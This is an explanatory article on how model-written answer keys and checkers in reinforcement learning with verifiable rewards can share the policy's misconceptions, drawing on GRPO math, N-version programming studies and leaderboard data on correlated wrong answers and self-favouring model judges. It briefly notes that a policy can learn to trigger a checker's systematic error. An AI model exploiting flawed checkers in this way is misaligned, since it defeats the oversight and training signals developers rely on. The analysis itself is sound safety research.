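# Correlated blind spots when one model family writes both answer keys and policies

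## How an answer key or checker written by a model becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer can check. The model attempts a task several times, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the ones marked right more likely. Early work relied mostly on math and programming problems that already came with answers or tests. Developers now also have language models write tasks, along with the stored answers or checking programs. If the model that wrote the check shares a misconception with the model in training, a wrong answer can earn full reward, and training makes the mistake more frequent instead of exposing it. How serious this is depends on how often models make the same mistakes and whether writing a check is less error-prone than answering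 the question.

### From reward to training

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, set out the usual loop. For each question the policy produces a group of G responses, and each response i receives a reward r of 1 or 0. An algorithm then has to convert those ones and zeros into changes to the policy. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It scores each response against the others in its group:

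$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage A is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses earn the reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each of the two gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the other six about −0.6. If only one of the eight earns the reward, its advantage rises to about +2.6. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the standard deviation is small when nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

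GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so a mistaken reasoning step that led to a rewarded answer is reinforced as much as the answer itself. The advantage depends on the reward, not on whether the response is true. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts, including false answers.

### Keys, checkers and judges

A language model can supply the reward as a stored answer, a checking program, or a verdict on each response. To compare the three, take the question "How many weekdays are there between Monday 5 October 2026 and Friday 9 October 2026?" "Between" can include both dates or exclude both. Suppose the people who run the training want both dates counted, so the correct answer is 5, but the author model (the model that writes the key or the check) excludes both and gets 3.

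If the author model writes an answer key, it stores the number 3. A response earns the reward if its final answer is 3 and nothing if it is 5. A wrong key causes wrong rewards on only one question, though an author model that misreads "between" once will probably misread it elsewhere. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a pipeline of this type, in which a model uses a knowledge source such as a text corpus to generate a question, its answer and the intermediate steps together.

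The author model can instead write a checker (many papers say "verifier"), a program that takes a response and returns 1 or 0. For the weekday task, the program would step through the calendar from one date to the other, count the days from Monday to Friday, and compare the count with the response. The misreading is now in the loop, which starts a day late and stops a day early. The program runs without errors but counts the wrong days. Because one checker serves every pair of dates from the task generator, the mistake recurs whenever the start or end date is a weekday. If both dates fall on a weekend, the two readings give the same count. There are five weekdays between Saturday 3 October and Sunday 11 October on either reading, so somebody who tests the checker on that pair will find nothing wrong.

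*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 environments, each with a question template, a problem generator and a checker. The sorting checker runs an ordinary sorting program and compares the results, much as the weekday checker does its own count. Other checkers don't have to solve the problem. The Sudoku checker only tests whether a filled grid obeys the rules, so it accepts any valid solution. For integration, the generator differentiates a function and asks the policy to integrate the derivative, and the checker compares the response with the original function. Such checkers can still be wrong if their author misreads the rules. For example, a Sudoku checker whose author forgot the condition on the subgrids would reward every grid with correct rows and columns.

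A model judge is a language model that reads the question and the response, sometimes with a reference answer, and decides whether the response is correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, covers judges that return 1 or 0 and judges that return a graded score. On the weekday task, the judge interprets "between" afresh each time, so it may approve 3 in one response and 5 in another. A response that argues well for its own reading may also change the judge's verdict, whereas wording can't affect the result of a loop. The misreading can also come from a rubric. In *Skill2Env* (2026), a single synthesis agent writes both the task and the rubric-based evaluator that scores it.

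Gupta and Joshi define two errors in which the reward the check returns differs from the reward the designer intends. A false positive is a wrong response that earns the reward, and a false negative is a correct response that doesn't. The false positive rate is the probability of the error among wrong responses, and the false negative rate is the probability among correct ones. In the misread weekday task, the answer 3 is a false positive and 5 is a false negative. When a group of eight responses contains both answers, GRPO makes 3 more likely and 5 less likely.

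Whether an error is random also matters. If a software fault flipped one reward in twenty by chance, correct answers would still earn a higher average reward over many samples. The weekday checker's error is systematic because it depends on the question and the response, so taking more samples doesn't average it out. Gupta and Joshi point out that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

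### Who writes the check and who learns from it

When the model that writes an answer key or checker misreads a task, the misreading does harm if the policy misreads the task the same way. The chance of that plausibly depends on how closely the two models are related.

The model that writes the answer key and the policy are most closely related when they are the same model. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training in which agents based on DeepSeek-V3.2 search the web, write questions with answers and check those answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 then trains on the result. Even here the match is imperfect, because the policy changes with every update while the stored questions stay the same.

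The author and the policy can also be two models from one family, meaning that they share a developer and much of their training data, architecture or base weights. This happens, for example, when a developer has its largest model write tasks for a smaller model in the same family.

In other projects, the model that writes the checkers comes from a different family than the model being trained. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rebuild 149 websites and write about 7,400 tasks with validation programs. They then used rejection fine-tuning, not GRPO, to train two small models from other developers, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, to reproduce attempts that passed such programs. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 write checkers for a Qwen policy.

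Finally, the key can come from a human or an external tool. Zeng and colleagues built all 400 of their environments by hand. DeepSeek's code-repair tasks mostly belong here too, because the tests come from code changes that DeepSeek collected on GitHub. The model helps filter the material and sets up the software in which the tests run.

### Model-written tasks in current training

*DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 85,267 tasks for training the model as an agent, a system that uses tools over many steps. Of these, 50,275 are search tasks with synthetic questions and real search tools, and 4,417 are general-agent tasks in which both the questions and the environments are synthetic. Together, these two groups make up about 64 percent of the agent tasks. The list does not cover ordinary mathematics and other training without tools.

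To make its general-agent tasks, DeepSeek has a synthesis agent, whose underlying model it does not name, fill a database and write a set of tools. The agent then proposes a simple task along with two Python functions, one that solves the task and one that checks the solution. If the solution fails the check, the agent changes either function until the solution passes, then makes the task harder and repeats the process. DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning on the tasks and kept those that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments.

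This procedure removes programs that crash, checkers that contradict their own solutions, and tasks that the policy never solves. It would not remove the misread weekday task, because if the solution function and the verification function both leave out the end dates, they return the same answer, 3, and the agent has no reason to change either.

Several pipelines from 2026 rely on similar agreement. In *ProgAgent* (2026), a constructor model writes the task, the checker and a reference solution, then repairs the data, tools, instruction or checker until the reference solution earns a reward of 1. The builder model in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) also writes applications, checkers and solvers, and uses the solver to confirm that the task is feasible. One of the methods in *Agent-World* (2026) has an agent attempt each generated task five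 times and keeps the task if at least two independent runs reach a consistent answer. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) adds variety by having a mix of open-source agents attempt each task and model judges cross-check the checker during task construction, though only the checker program supplies the reward during training.

Model-generated tasks need some kind of filtering. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6 percent of the tasks in unfiltered model-generated web environments had an executable path to completion within the allowed bounds. Defects like these are the easier ones to find, because attempting the task exposes them.

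Some developers divide the writing among several agents. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Scale-SWE, a pipeline for programming tasks in which one agent builds the environment, another writes the unit tests and a third writes the problem statement. However, the same model can act as all three agents.

By September 2026 DeepSeek was training its model to write better tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system, and describes rewarding the model for tasks that are difficult and free of critical flaws. DeepSeek credits synthesized data and environments with essentially all of the gains it observed in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, but says that the model's ability to construct its own tasks "remains far from perfect". The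 two DeepSeek reports show that model-written tasks are central to training at one major developer, and the academic pipelines suggest that the practice is spreading, but these sources give no basis for estimating what share of tasks are model-written at other laboratories.

### Two positions on the risk

One position is that model-written checks fail where nobody is likely to notice. Models learn from overlapping data, so the policy is more likely than chance to share a misconception with the model that wrote the key. If the policy does not share it, the wrong key does limited harm, because no response matches, every reward is zero, and GRPO leaves the policy unchanged. If the policy does share it, the wrong answer appears in the group, matches the key and becomes more frequent, while the average reward rises just as it would if the policy were improving. On this view, filtering out keys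 on which models disagree is little help, since wrong keys that match a shared misconception pass the filter. Zeng and colleagues warned of incorrect model-written problems and checkers when they explained why they preferred manual construction. They had also tried to have frontier models build environments, and found it hard to get unambiguous question templates and robust checkers without human intervention.

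The opposing position is that executable checkers deserve more trust than model judges because checking is easier than solving. DeepSeek gives the example of a three-day trip from Hangzhou on which no city, hotel, attraction or restaurant may repeat and the limits on other spending depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding such an itinerary requires searching many combinations, while a proposed one can be checked condition by condition. If a checker only tests conditions, the model that writes it doesn't have to produce an answer, so it could write a sound check for a problem it would get wrong. A checker can also run programs where the policy has to reason without them, an advantage that Zeng and colleagues deliberately built into their environments. Chae and colleagues add that an executable check gives deterministic decisions that people can audit, while a model judge introduces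 its own uncertainty in each case.

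## Why shared mistakes turn wrong keys into rewards for wrong answers

The harm from a wrong key depends on how often the policy makes the same mistake as the key's author. Software engineers studied nearly the same problem in the 1980s, when they asked how often programs written by different people would fail on the same input. Their probability model applies to answer keys with few changes.

### Programs written separately that failed together

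In N-version programming, several people write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority's output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and stayed mostly within safety-critical systems because extra versions were expensive, but people are trying it again now that language models write programs cheaply. The hope was that versions would fail independently, so that two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on only one in a million.

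In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They suspected that people who work separately on a hard problem still tend to make the same mistakes. Some engineers had proposed testing programs by running two versions and counting the output as correct whenever both agreed. Earlier experiments had done this, so they could have missed any error that both versions shared. Pipelines that keep a generated task when a solver and a checker agree have the same weakness.

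For the experiment, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program, which had already been tested on several million cases in an earlier project.

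Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was correct on 99 percent of inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same rates. On two of those 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed together. The excess can't be explained by students having shared a classroom, because in a preliminary analysis every common fault appeared at both universities.

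About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, yet only eight inputs made more than one of them fail. Other students tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 of the inputs where the second did. So whether a shared misconception produces errors on the same inputs also depends on the rest of the program.

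Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They also hypothesized that compilers and tests catch the unusual slips, so the remaining faults are more often "typical human misconceptions". If the same is true of model-written checkers, filters that remove crashing programs and unsolvable tasks will leave a higher proportion of misconceptions among the remaining errors.

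The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. It was also controversial, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some proponents of N-version programming had made inaccurate statements about their work. However, *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), reports that other experiments gave similar results. The review also corrects the common misreading that extra versions did not help. In Knight and Leveson's data, systems that took a majority vote of three programs were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs, though this gain was smaller than independence would predict.

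### Why separate authors make errors on the same questions

A year before Knight and Leveson's journal paper, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail together even if their authors have no contact. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible authors whose program would fail on input x. Littlewood and colleagues call θ(x) the difficulty of the input.

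Now pick two programmers at random. On a given input x, each one's program fails with probability θ(x), and one failure has no influence on the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall probability, average this over all the inputs X that the programs will meet. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}[\theta(X)]$$

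If two programs from the same population failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared mean. The actual probability is the squared mean plus the variance, which is never negative, so on average they fail together at least that often. They fail independently only if practically every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

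They illustrate this with two coins. Suppose each coin shows tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one always applies to both coins. Each coin then shows tails half the time. If the coins were independent, both would show tails with probability 0.25, but the actual probability is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26. The coins match more often because they share the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

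If one program fails on an input, that is therefore evidence that the input is hard and that another program will fail on it too. Littlewood and colleagues give the probability of a second failure after a first as the mean difficulty plus the ratio of the variance to the mean. That probability can be large even when the mean is tiny. A model that answers almost every question correctly may still get the same few wrong nearly every time.

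The argument arguably fits language models better than it fits programmers. Two programmers who never talk may have learned from the same textbook, so their independence on a given input is an idealization. Two samples from one model, with the same prompt, really are independent draws. Their errors still pile up on the same questions because the model has the same chance of error on each question both times. (The fit is less exact when the author writes a key under one prompt and the policy answers under another, since the prompt can change which questions are hard.)

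Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that come from two different development methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B(X)] + \operatorname{Cov}[\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)]$$

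If both methods find the same inputs hard, the covariance is positive and the programs fail together more often than independent ones would. If inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often. The covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data. Littlewood and colleagues cite a negative example but call it rather contrived, and they say nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. But they also think two methods will always differ somewhat, so using a single method for both programs is the most pessimistic case.

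For answer keys, A is the model that writes the key and B is the policy. The variance formula applies if they are the same model, and the covariance formula if they are different.

### The same number of wrong keys, with different effects

An invented example shows how much shared mistakes can matter. Suppose a policy errs with probability 0.02 on 90 percent of questions and 0.8 on the hard 10 percent. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 9.8 percent. Compare three authors that each write one key per question and get 9.8 percent of their keys wrong. The first is the same model as the policy. The second's hard tenth is random with respect to the policy's, so their errors are independent. The third's hard tenth lies entirely among questions that are easy for the policy.

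| Author of the key | Wrong keys | Key and policy both wrong | Key wrong, policy correct | Chance that the policy errs, given a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the policy | 9.8% | 6.4% | 3.4% | 66% |
| Unrelated hard questions | 9.8% | 0.96% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| Different hard questions | 9.8% | 0.35% | 9.4% | 3.6% |

The three authors write equally many wrong keys, but they differ in how often the policy is wrong on the same questions. An audit that only counted wrong keys would not detect this difference. A wrong key gives a false negative when the policy is correct, and may give a false positive when the policy is wrong too. When the same model writes the keys instead of an unrelated author, most of the false negatives become possible false positives.

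Cases where both the key and the response are wrong are only possible false positives, because the response must also match the key to be rewarded. If the correct answer is 5, the key is 3 and the policy answers 4, the reward is 0, as it would be with a correct key. Eckhardt and Lee counted simultaneous failures whether or not the outputs were identical, because they had critical systems in mind and conservatively treated both kinds as dangerous. Knight and Leveson likewise recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results was wrong. Their figures therefore cover correlated errors in general, whereas a reward for a wrong answer requires the narrower case of a shared misconception.

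The share of the 6.4 percent that becomes false positives therefore depends on how wrong answers are distributed. On four-option multiple-choice questions, two models that picked among the three wrong options at random would agree a third of the time, so about 2.1 percent of all responses would be false positives. Random slips in long calculations would almost never produce the same wrong answer. But a tempting misreading could lead to nearly every wrong answer, and the false-positive rate would then approach the full 6.4 percent. We can only find out which of these cases is typical by measuring real models.

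A checker program has no stored answer, so a wrong response earns the reward when it falls in the set that the program wrongly accepts. That set may be small or large. The misread weekday checker accepts one number for each pair of dates, so the policy has to make the same off-by-one error to earn the reward. The Sudoku checker without the subgrid condition accepts every grid with correct rows and columns, so many different wrong grids earn the reward.

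Asking the author model several times and storing the majority answer helps little when the questions differ this much in difficulty. Suppose each question has only one wrong answer that the model ever gives. If the model were equally likely to err on every question, a majority of three would cut the share of wrong keys from 9.8 to 2.7 percent. In the example, the share only falls to 9.1 percent, because the majority is usually wrong on the hard tenth of the questions. With five votes it rises to 9.4 percent, and it approaches 10 percent as the number of votes grows. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in software: when more than half of the population of program versions would fail on an input, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely.

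A different author isn't necessarily better. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a very different development method may produce programs so unreliable that the pair ends up worse. If an author erred on 30 percent of questions, whatever their difficulty, its mistakes would coincide with the policy's on just 2.9 percent, but it would write three times as many wrong keys. Most of these would cause correct answers to go unrewarded. Whether this is an improvement depends on how each kind of error affects training.

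### One training group with a wrong key

In the earlier weekday question, the correct answer is 5 but the key is 3. The policy samples eight responses, three with the answer 3 and five with the answer 5. The three that match the key get a reward of 1, and the five correct responses get 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so GRPO gives each match an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29 and each correct response an advantage of (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77.

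| Responses that match the wrong key | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | (no matches) | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | (no correct responses) |

The table assumes that every response is either 3 or 5. If two of the five non-matching responses had been 4, they would also have received an advantage of −0.77. A response with the misconception gets its largest positive advantage when the misconception is rare in the group, and a correct response gets its largest penalty when it is the only correct one left.

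Training strengthens a misconception whenever some but not all responses in a group match the wrong key. If the policy gives the wrong answer with probability 0.8, this happens in 83 percent of groups of eight responses. Even a policy that gives the wrong answer once in 50 responses will produce at least one match in 15 percent of groups. If the question comes up ten times and the probability stays the same, the chance of at least one match rises to about 80 percent.

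So a wrong key leaves the policy unchanged only if the policy almost never gives the same wrong answer. In that case, training on the question wastes computation and the policy misses a chance to learn the correct answer, but a developer can see that the policy never succeeds on the question and investigate why.

If all eight responses match the wrong key, the group has no effect on training either, but the developer sees eight rewards of 1. The policy keeps the misconception it had before training, and the question looks like one it has mastered. Held-out questions would not reveal the misconception if the same author model wrote their keys and made the same mistake.

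Filtering tasks by success rate can increase the share of wrong keys that match the policy's own mistakes. DeepSeek kept general-agent tasks that its policy passed at least once in 100 attempts. This filter would remove a task with a wrong checker if the policy never made the mistake that the checker accepts. If the policy made that mistake once in 50 attempts on average, the task would have about an 87 percent chance of being kept. The filter is a sensible way to remove impossible tasks, but among tasks with wrong checkers, it tends to keep those that can reinforce the policy's mistakes.

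The invented example can be extended to a whole training run. Suppose the policy writes one key per question for itself, each question has a single tempting wrong answer, and training continues until the policy always gives the stored answer. Response and key agree on 93.3 percent of questions at the start, counting both correct and wrong matches, and on 100 percent at the end. True accuracy is 90.2 percent at both points, because the policy has copied its wrong keys along with its correct ones. On hard questions, it goes from erring four times in five on each one to always erring on four-fifths of them and never on the rest. The reward curve would look like steady improvement. Unlike real training, however, this calculation treats each question in isolation.

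### Why the theory of random noise gives false comfort

There is a well-developed argument that reinforcement learning can tolerate quite bad rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the check as a noisy channel with a fixed false positive rate (FPR) and a fixed false negative rate (FNR). If R* is the true reward, the expected value of the observed reward R is

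$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid R^*] = (1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR})\,R^* + \mathrm{FPR}$$

As long as the two rates add up to less than 1, correct responses still earn more on average than wrong ones, though the noise shrinks the difference.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for GRPO. They use Youden's index, a statistic from 1950 that measures how well a test separates two classes:

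$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

A perfect check has J = 1, and a check that rewards correct and wrong responses equally often has J = 0. If J is negative, wrong responses earn the reward more often than correct ones. Let p be the probability that the policy gives a wrong response to a question. In the simplest version of their model, p changes over time as

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

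where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. With a positive J, wrong responses die out. With J = 0 there is no systematic change, and with a negative J wrong responses take over. Rad and colleagues trained the model Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial noise in the rewards and found the predicted reversal around J = 0.

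When J is positive, they describe the effect of noise as "rate, not fate": it slows training (about twice as many steps for J = 0.5) but doesn't change where training ends up. If this applied to model-written keys, a developer could accept a fair number of errors and make up for them with more computation.

The result assumes that the error probabilities depend only on whether a response is correct or wrong, not on which question it answers or which wrong answer it gives. Shared errors violate this assumption. It requires errors to be random in Gupta and Joshi's sense, but the errors in a stored key are systematic.

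Youden's index becomes more informative if one calculates it for each question separately:

- A correct key has no false positives or false negatives (assuming that the comparison itself works), so J = 1 and the policy learns the correct answer.
- A wrong key that no response matches refuses every correct response and rewards nothing. Its false negative rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0, so J = 0.
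- A wrong key that matches a fraction m of the policy's wrong responses has a false negative rate of 1 and a false positive rate of m, so J = −m.

A single shared misconception is thus enough to make J negative on the question it affects, however accurate the other keys are. This is consistent with the equation, which Rad and colleagues apply to one prompt at a time. It is risky to measure the error rates over a whole dataset and expect the result to hold for every question. In the invented example, if the same model is both key writer and policy and all coinciding errors give the same answer, the pooled false positive rate is 66 percent and the pooled false negative rate is 3.7 percent, so J is about 0.31. On nearly a tenth of the questions the key pulls the policy towards a wrong answer, even though a J of 0.31 would suggest slow training that ends in perfect accuracy.

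By the same equation, when every wrong response matches the wrong key, the wrong answer spreads just as a correct answer would under a perfect check. It spreads fastest when the policy gives it about half the time, and about 45 times slower when the policy gives it once in 50 responses. The large advantage of a rare match doesn't make up for how seldom it occurs. Rad and colleagues also point out that an answer with zero initial probability can't spread at all. A misconception the policy already shows fairly often is therefore much more dangerous than one it could in principle be led into.

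The theory can fail on a single question when the checker is lenient, even if J is positive. In the earlier Sudoku example, the checker ignores subgrids. If 20 percent of the policy's grids are correct, 50 percent have correct rows and columns but wrong subgrids, and 30 percent have errors in the rows or columns, the checker accepts all the correct grids and five-eighths of the wrong ones. J is then 1 − 0.625 − 0 = 0.375, so wrong grids should disappear. But correct grids and grids with wrong subgrids get the same reward. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of response earn the reward equally, the kind with the highest initial probability comes to dominate. If that result applies to the two kinds of accepted grid, the wrong kind dominates, because it starts at 50 percent and the correct kind at 20 percent. J doesn't capture this because it averages over wrong responses, and the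 outcome depends on which ones the checker accepts.

Rad and colleagues acknowledge that AI-written labels can introduce systematic biases as well as random noise. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise describes real-world noise as often systematic, and distinguishes wrong annotations from faults in the program that compares answers. Cai and colleagues introduce false negatives with the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the stored answer is 1/3. Even this error is systematic, because it depends on the form of the response and will recur whenever the policy leaves a fraction unreduced.

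*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) gives a better reason for optimism. It studies training a policy on the majority answer among its own samples. These majority answers often share the policy's mistakes, but they can do less harm than the reasoning above suggests, because reinforcement learning updates one set of parameters from many questions at once. If wrong labels on different questions push the parameters in different directions, their effects largely cancel, while whatever the correctly labelled questions have in common adds up. In the paper's measurements, a pretrained model's errors were mostly specific to single questions and did cancel in this way. The measurements cover only nine training steps, over which the errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk would.

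This weakens the calculation that treats each question in isolation, and makes scattered wrong keys look less worrying, but it helps much less with misconceptions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts that correct labels will matter most in fields with widely shared misconceptions, where errors recur across many questions, or when training returns to the same questions until the errors build up. A slip in one multiplication should cancel, but the weekday checker's off-by-one error recurs across many dates and pushes the policy towards the same misreading each time.

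## How often language models make the same mistakes

Much of the evidence on how often two models give the same wrong answer comes from public leaderboards, which record hundreds of models' answers to the same questions.

### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two leaderboards. One, run by the model-hosting site Hugging Face, has answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford's HELM, has answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

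When two models both answer one of HELM's four-option questions incorrectly, they would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance. On average, they did so 60 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, the average was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent by chance. In the invented example from the previous section, the key and the policy were both wrong on 6.4 percent of responses. If their wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, about 3.8 percent of all responses would be false positives, compared with 2.1 percent if they matched a third of the time.

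Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models did so 97 percent of the time, which is unsurprising because one builds on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87 percent of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A difference in company between the author model and the policy is therefore weak evidence that they make different mistakes.

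In a regression on the Hugging Face data, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement between models, and a shared base architecture with another 7.6 points. On HELM, a shared developer was associated with only 2.2 points more agreement, and accuracy mattered more. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 74 percent agreement on HELM instead of 60. The same difference in accuracy adds about 5 points on Hugging Face.

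In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated, and again more so among accurate models. This evidence is weaker because the ratings are subjective and any quirk of the human rater affects every model's deviation.

In an experiment that comes close to simulating a model-written answer key, Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as correct and scored other models against them. Models less accurate than the reference model got scores that were too high, because wrong answers they shared with it counted as correct. This inflation was often largest for models from the same developer as the reference model. More accurate models got scores that were too low, because they lost credit wherever they were right and the reference model was wrong. A developer that has its largest model write keys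 for a smaller one is in the first situation, where scores were too high.

The models on these leaderboards are now old, but newer ones also converge on wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions written by law students and lawyers and reviewed by experts. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. This figure is probably not comparable with the 60 percent on HELM. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, its chance level is much higher than a third. With two failing models, for example, random guessing would give 67 percent on average, because the share is one half even when the two disagree.

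A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3 percent of the Colombian questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Some of the vote's shortfall comes from its weaker models, not from shared errors. But the average model scored about 75 percent, and a majority vote of 15 models with that accuracy and independent errors would get about 98 percent right.

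*TutorCaseBench* (2026), a benchmark about supporting students with challenging behaviour, gives a figure that is easier to interpret. All 11 models missed 17.5 percent of its 2,537 multiple-choice questions, and on 40.3 percent of those, all 11 chose the same wrong option. Even with only two wrong options to choose from, 11 models guessing at random would all coincide about once in a thousand times. So on roughly 7 percent of the whole benchmark, the models were unanimous and the key disagreed with them. If one of these models had written the key, a filter that asked the other ten to confirm it would have let every one of these answers through. (Questions about how to handle a difficult student may of course have more than one defensible answer.)

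### A similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Two independent models with 90 percent accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this. It takes the observed share of such questions, subtracts the share expected from the models' accuracies alone, and divides by the largest value that difference could take.

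Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, saw two problems with error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models are. Their replacement is Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Its first ingredient is the observed agreement

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

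where D is the set of questions and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o of question x. The inner sum is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one from its own probabilities. The agreement expected from independent models is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{n_x - 1}$$

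where p̄ is a model's average probability on the correct option and nₓ is the number of options. The first term covers agreement on correct answers. The second covers agreement on wrong answers, on the assumption that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is the excess over chance as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

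It is 0 for models that agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 for models that always agree.

Suppose two fully confident models answer 100 four-option questions. Each gets 80 right, and they are both wrong on the same 15, so they are both right on 75. If they give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 15, they agree on 87 questions. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.653, so CAPA is (0.87 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.63. If their wrong answers never match, CAPA falls to 0.28, while error consistency is 0.69 in both cases. This difference matters for an answer key because a wrong answer earns a reward only if it matches the key's wrong answer. But CAPA can be well above zero even when the models share no misconceptions, because they fail on the same questions.

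Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether model judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges decided whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without seeing a reference answer. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because similar models also tend to be accurate. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct, compared with 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 percent against 41 percent.

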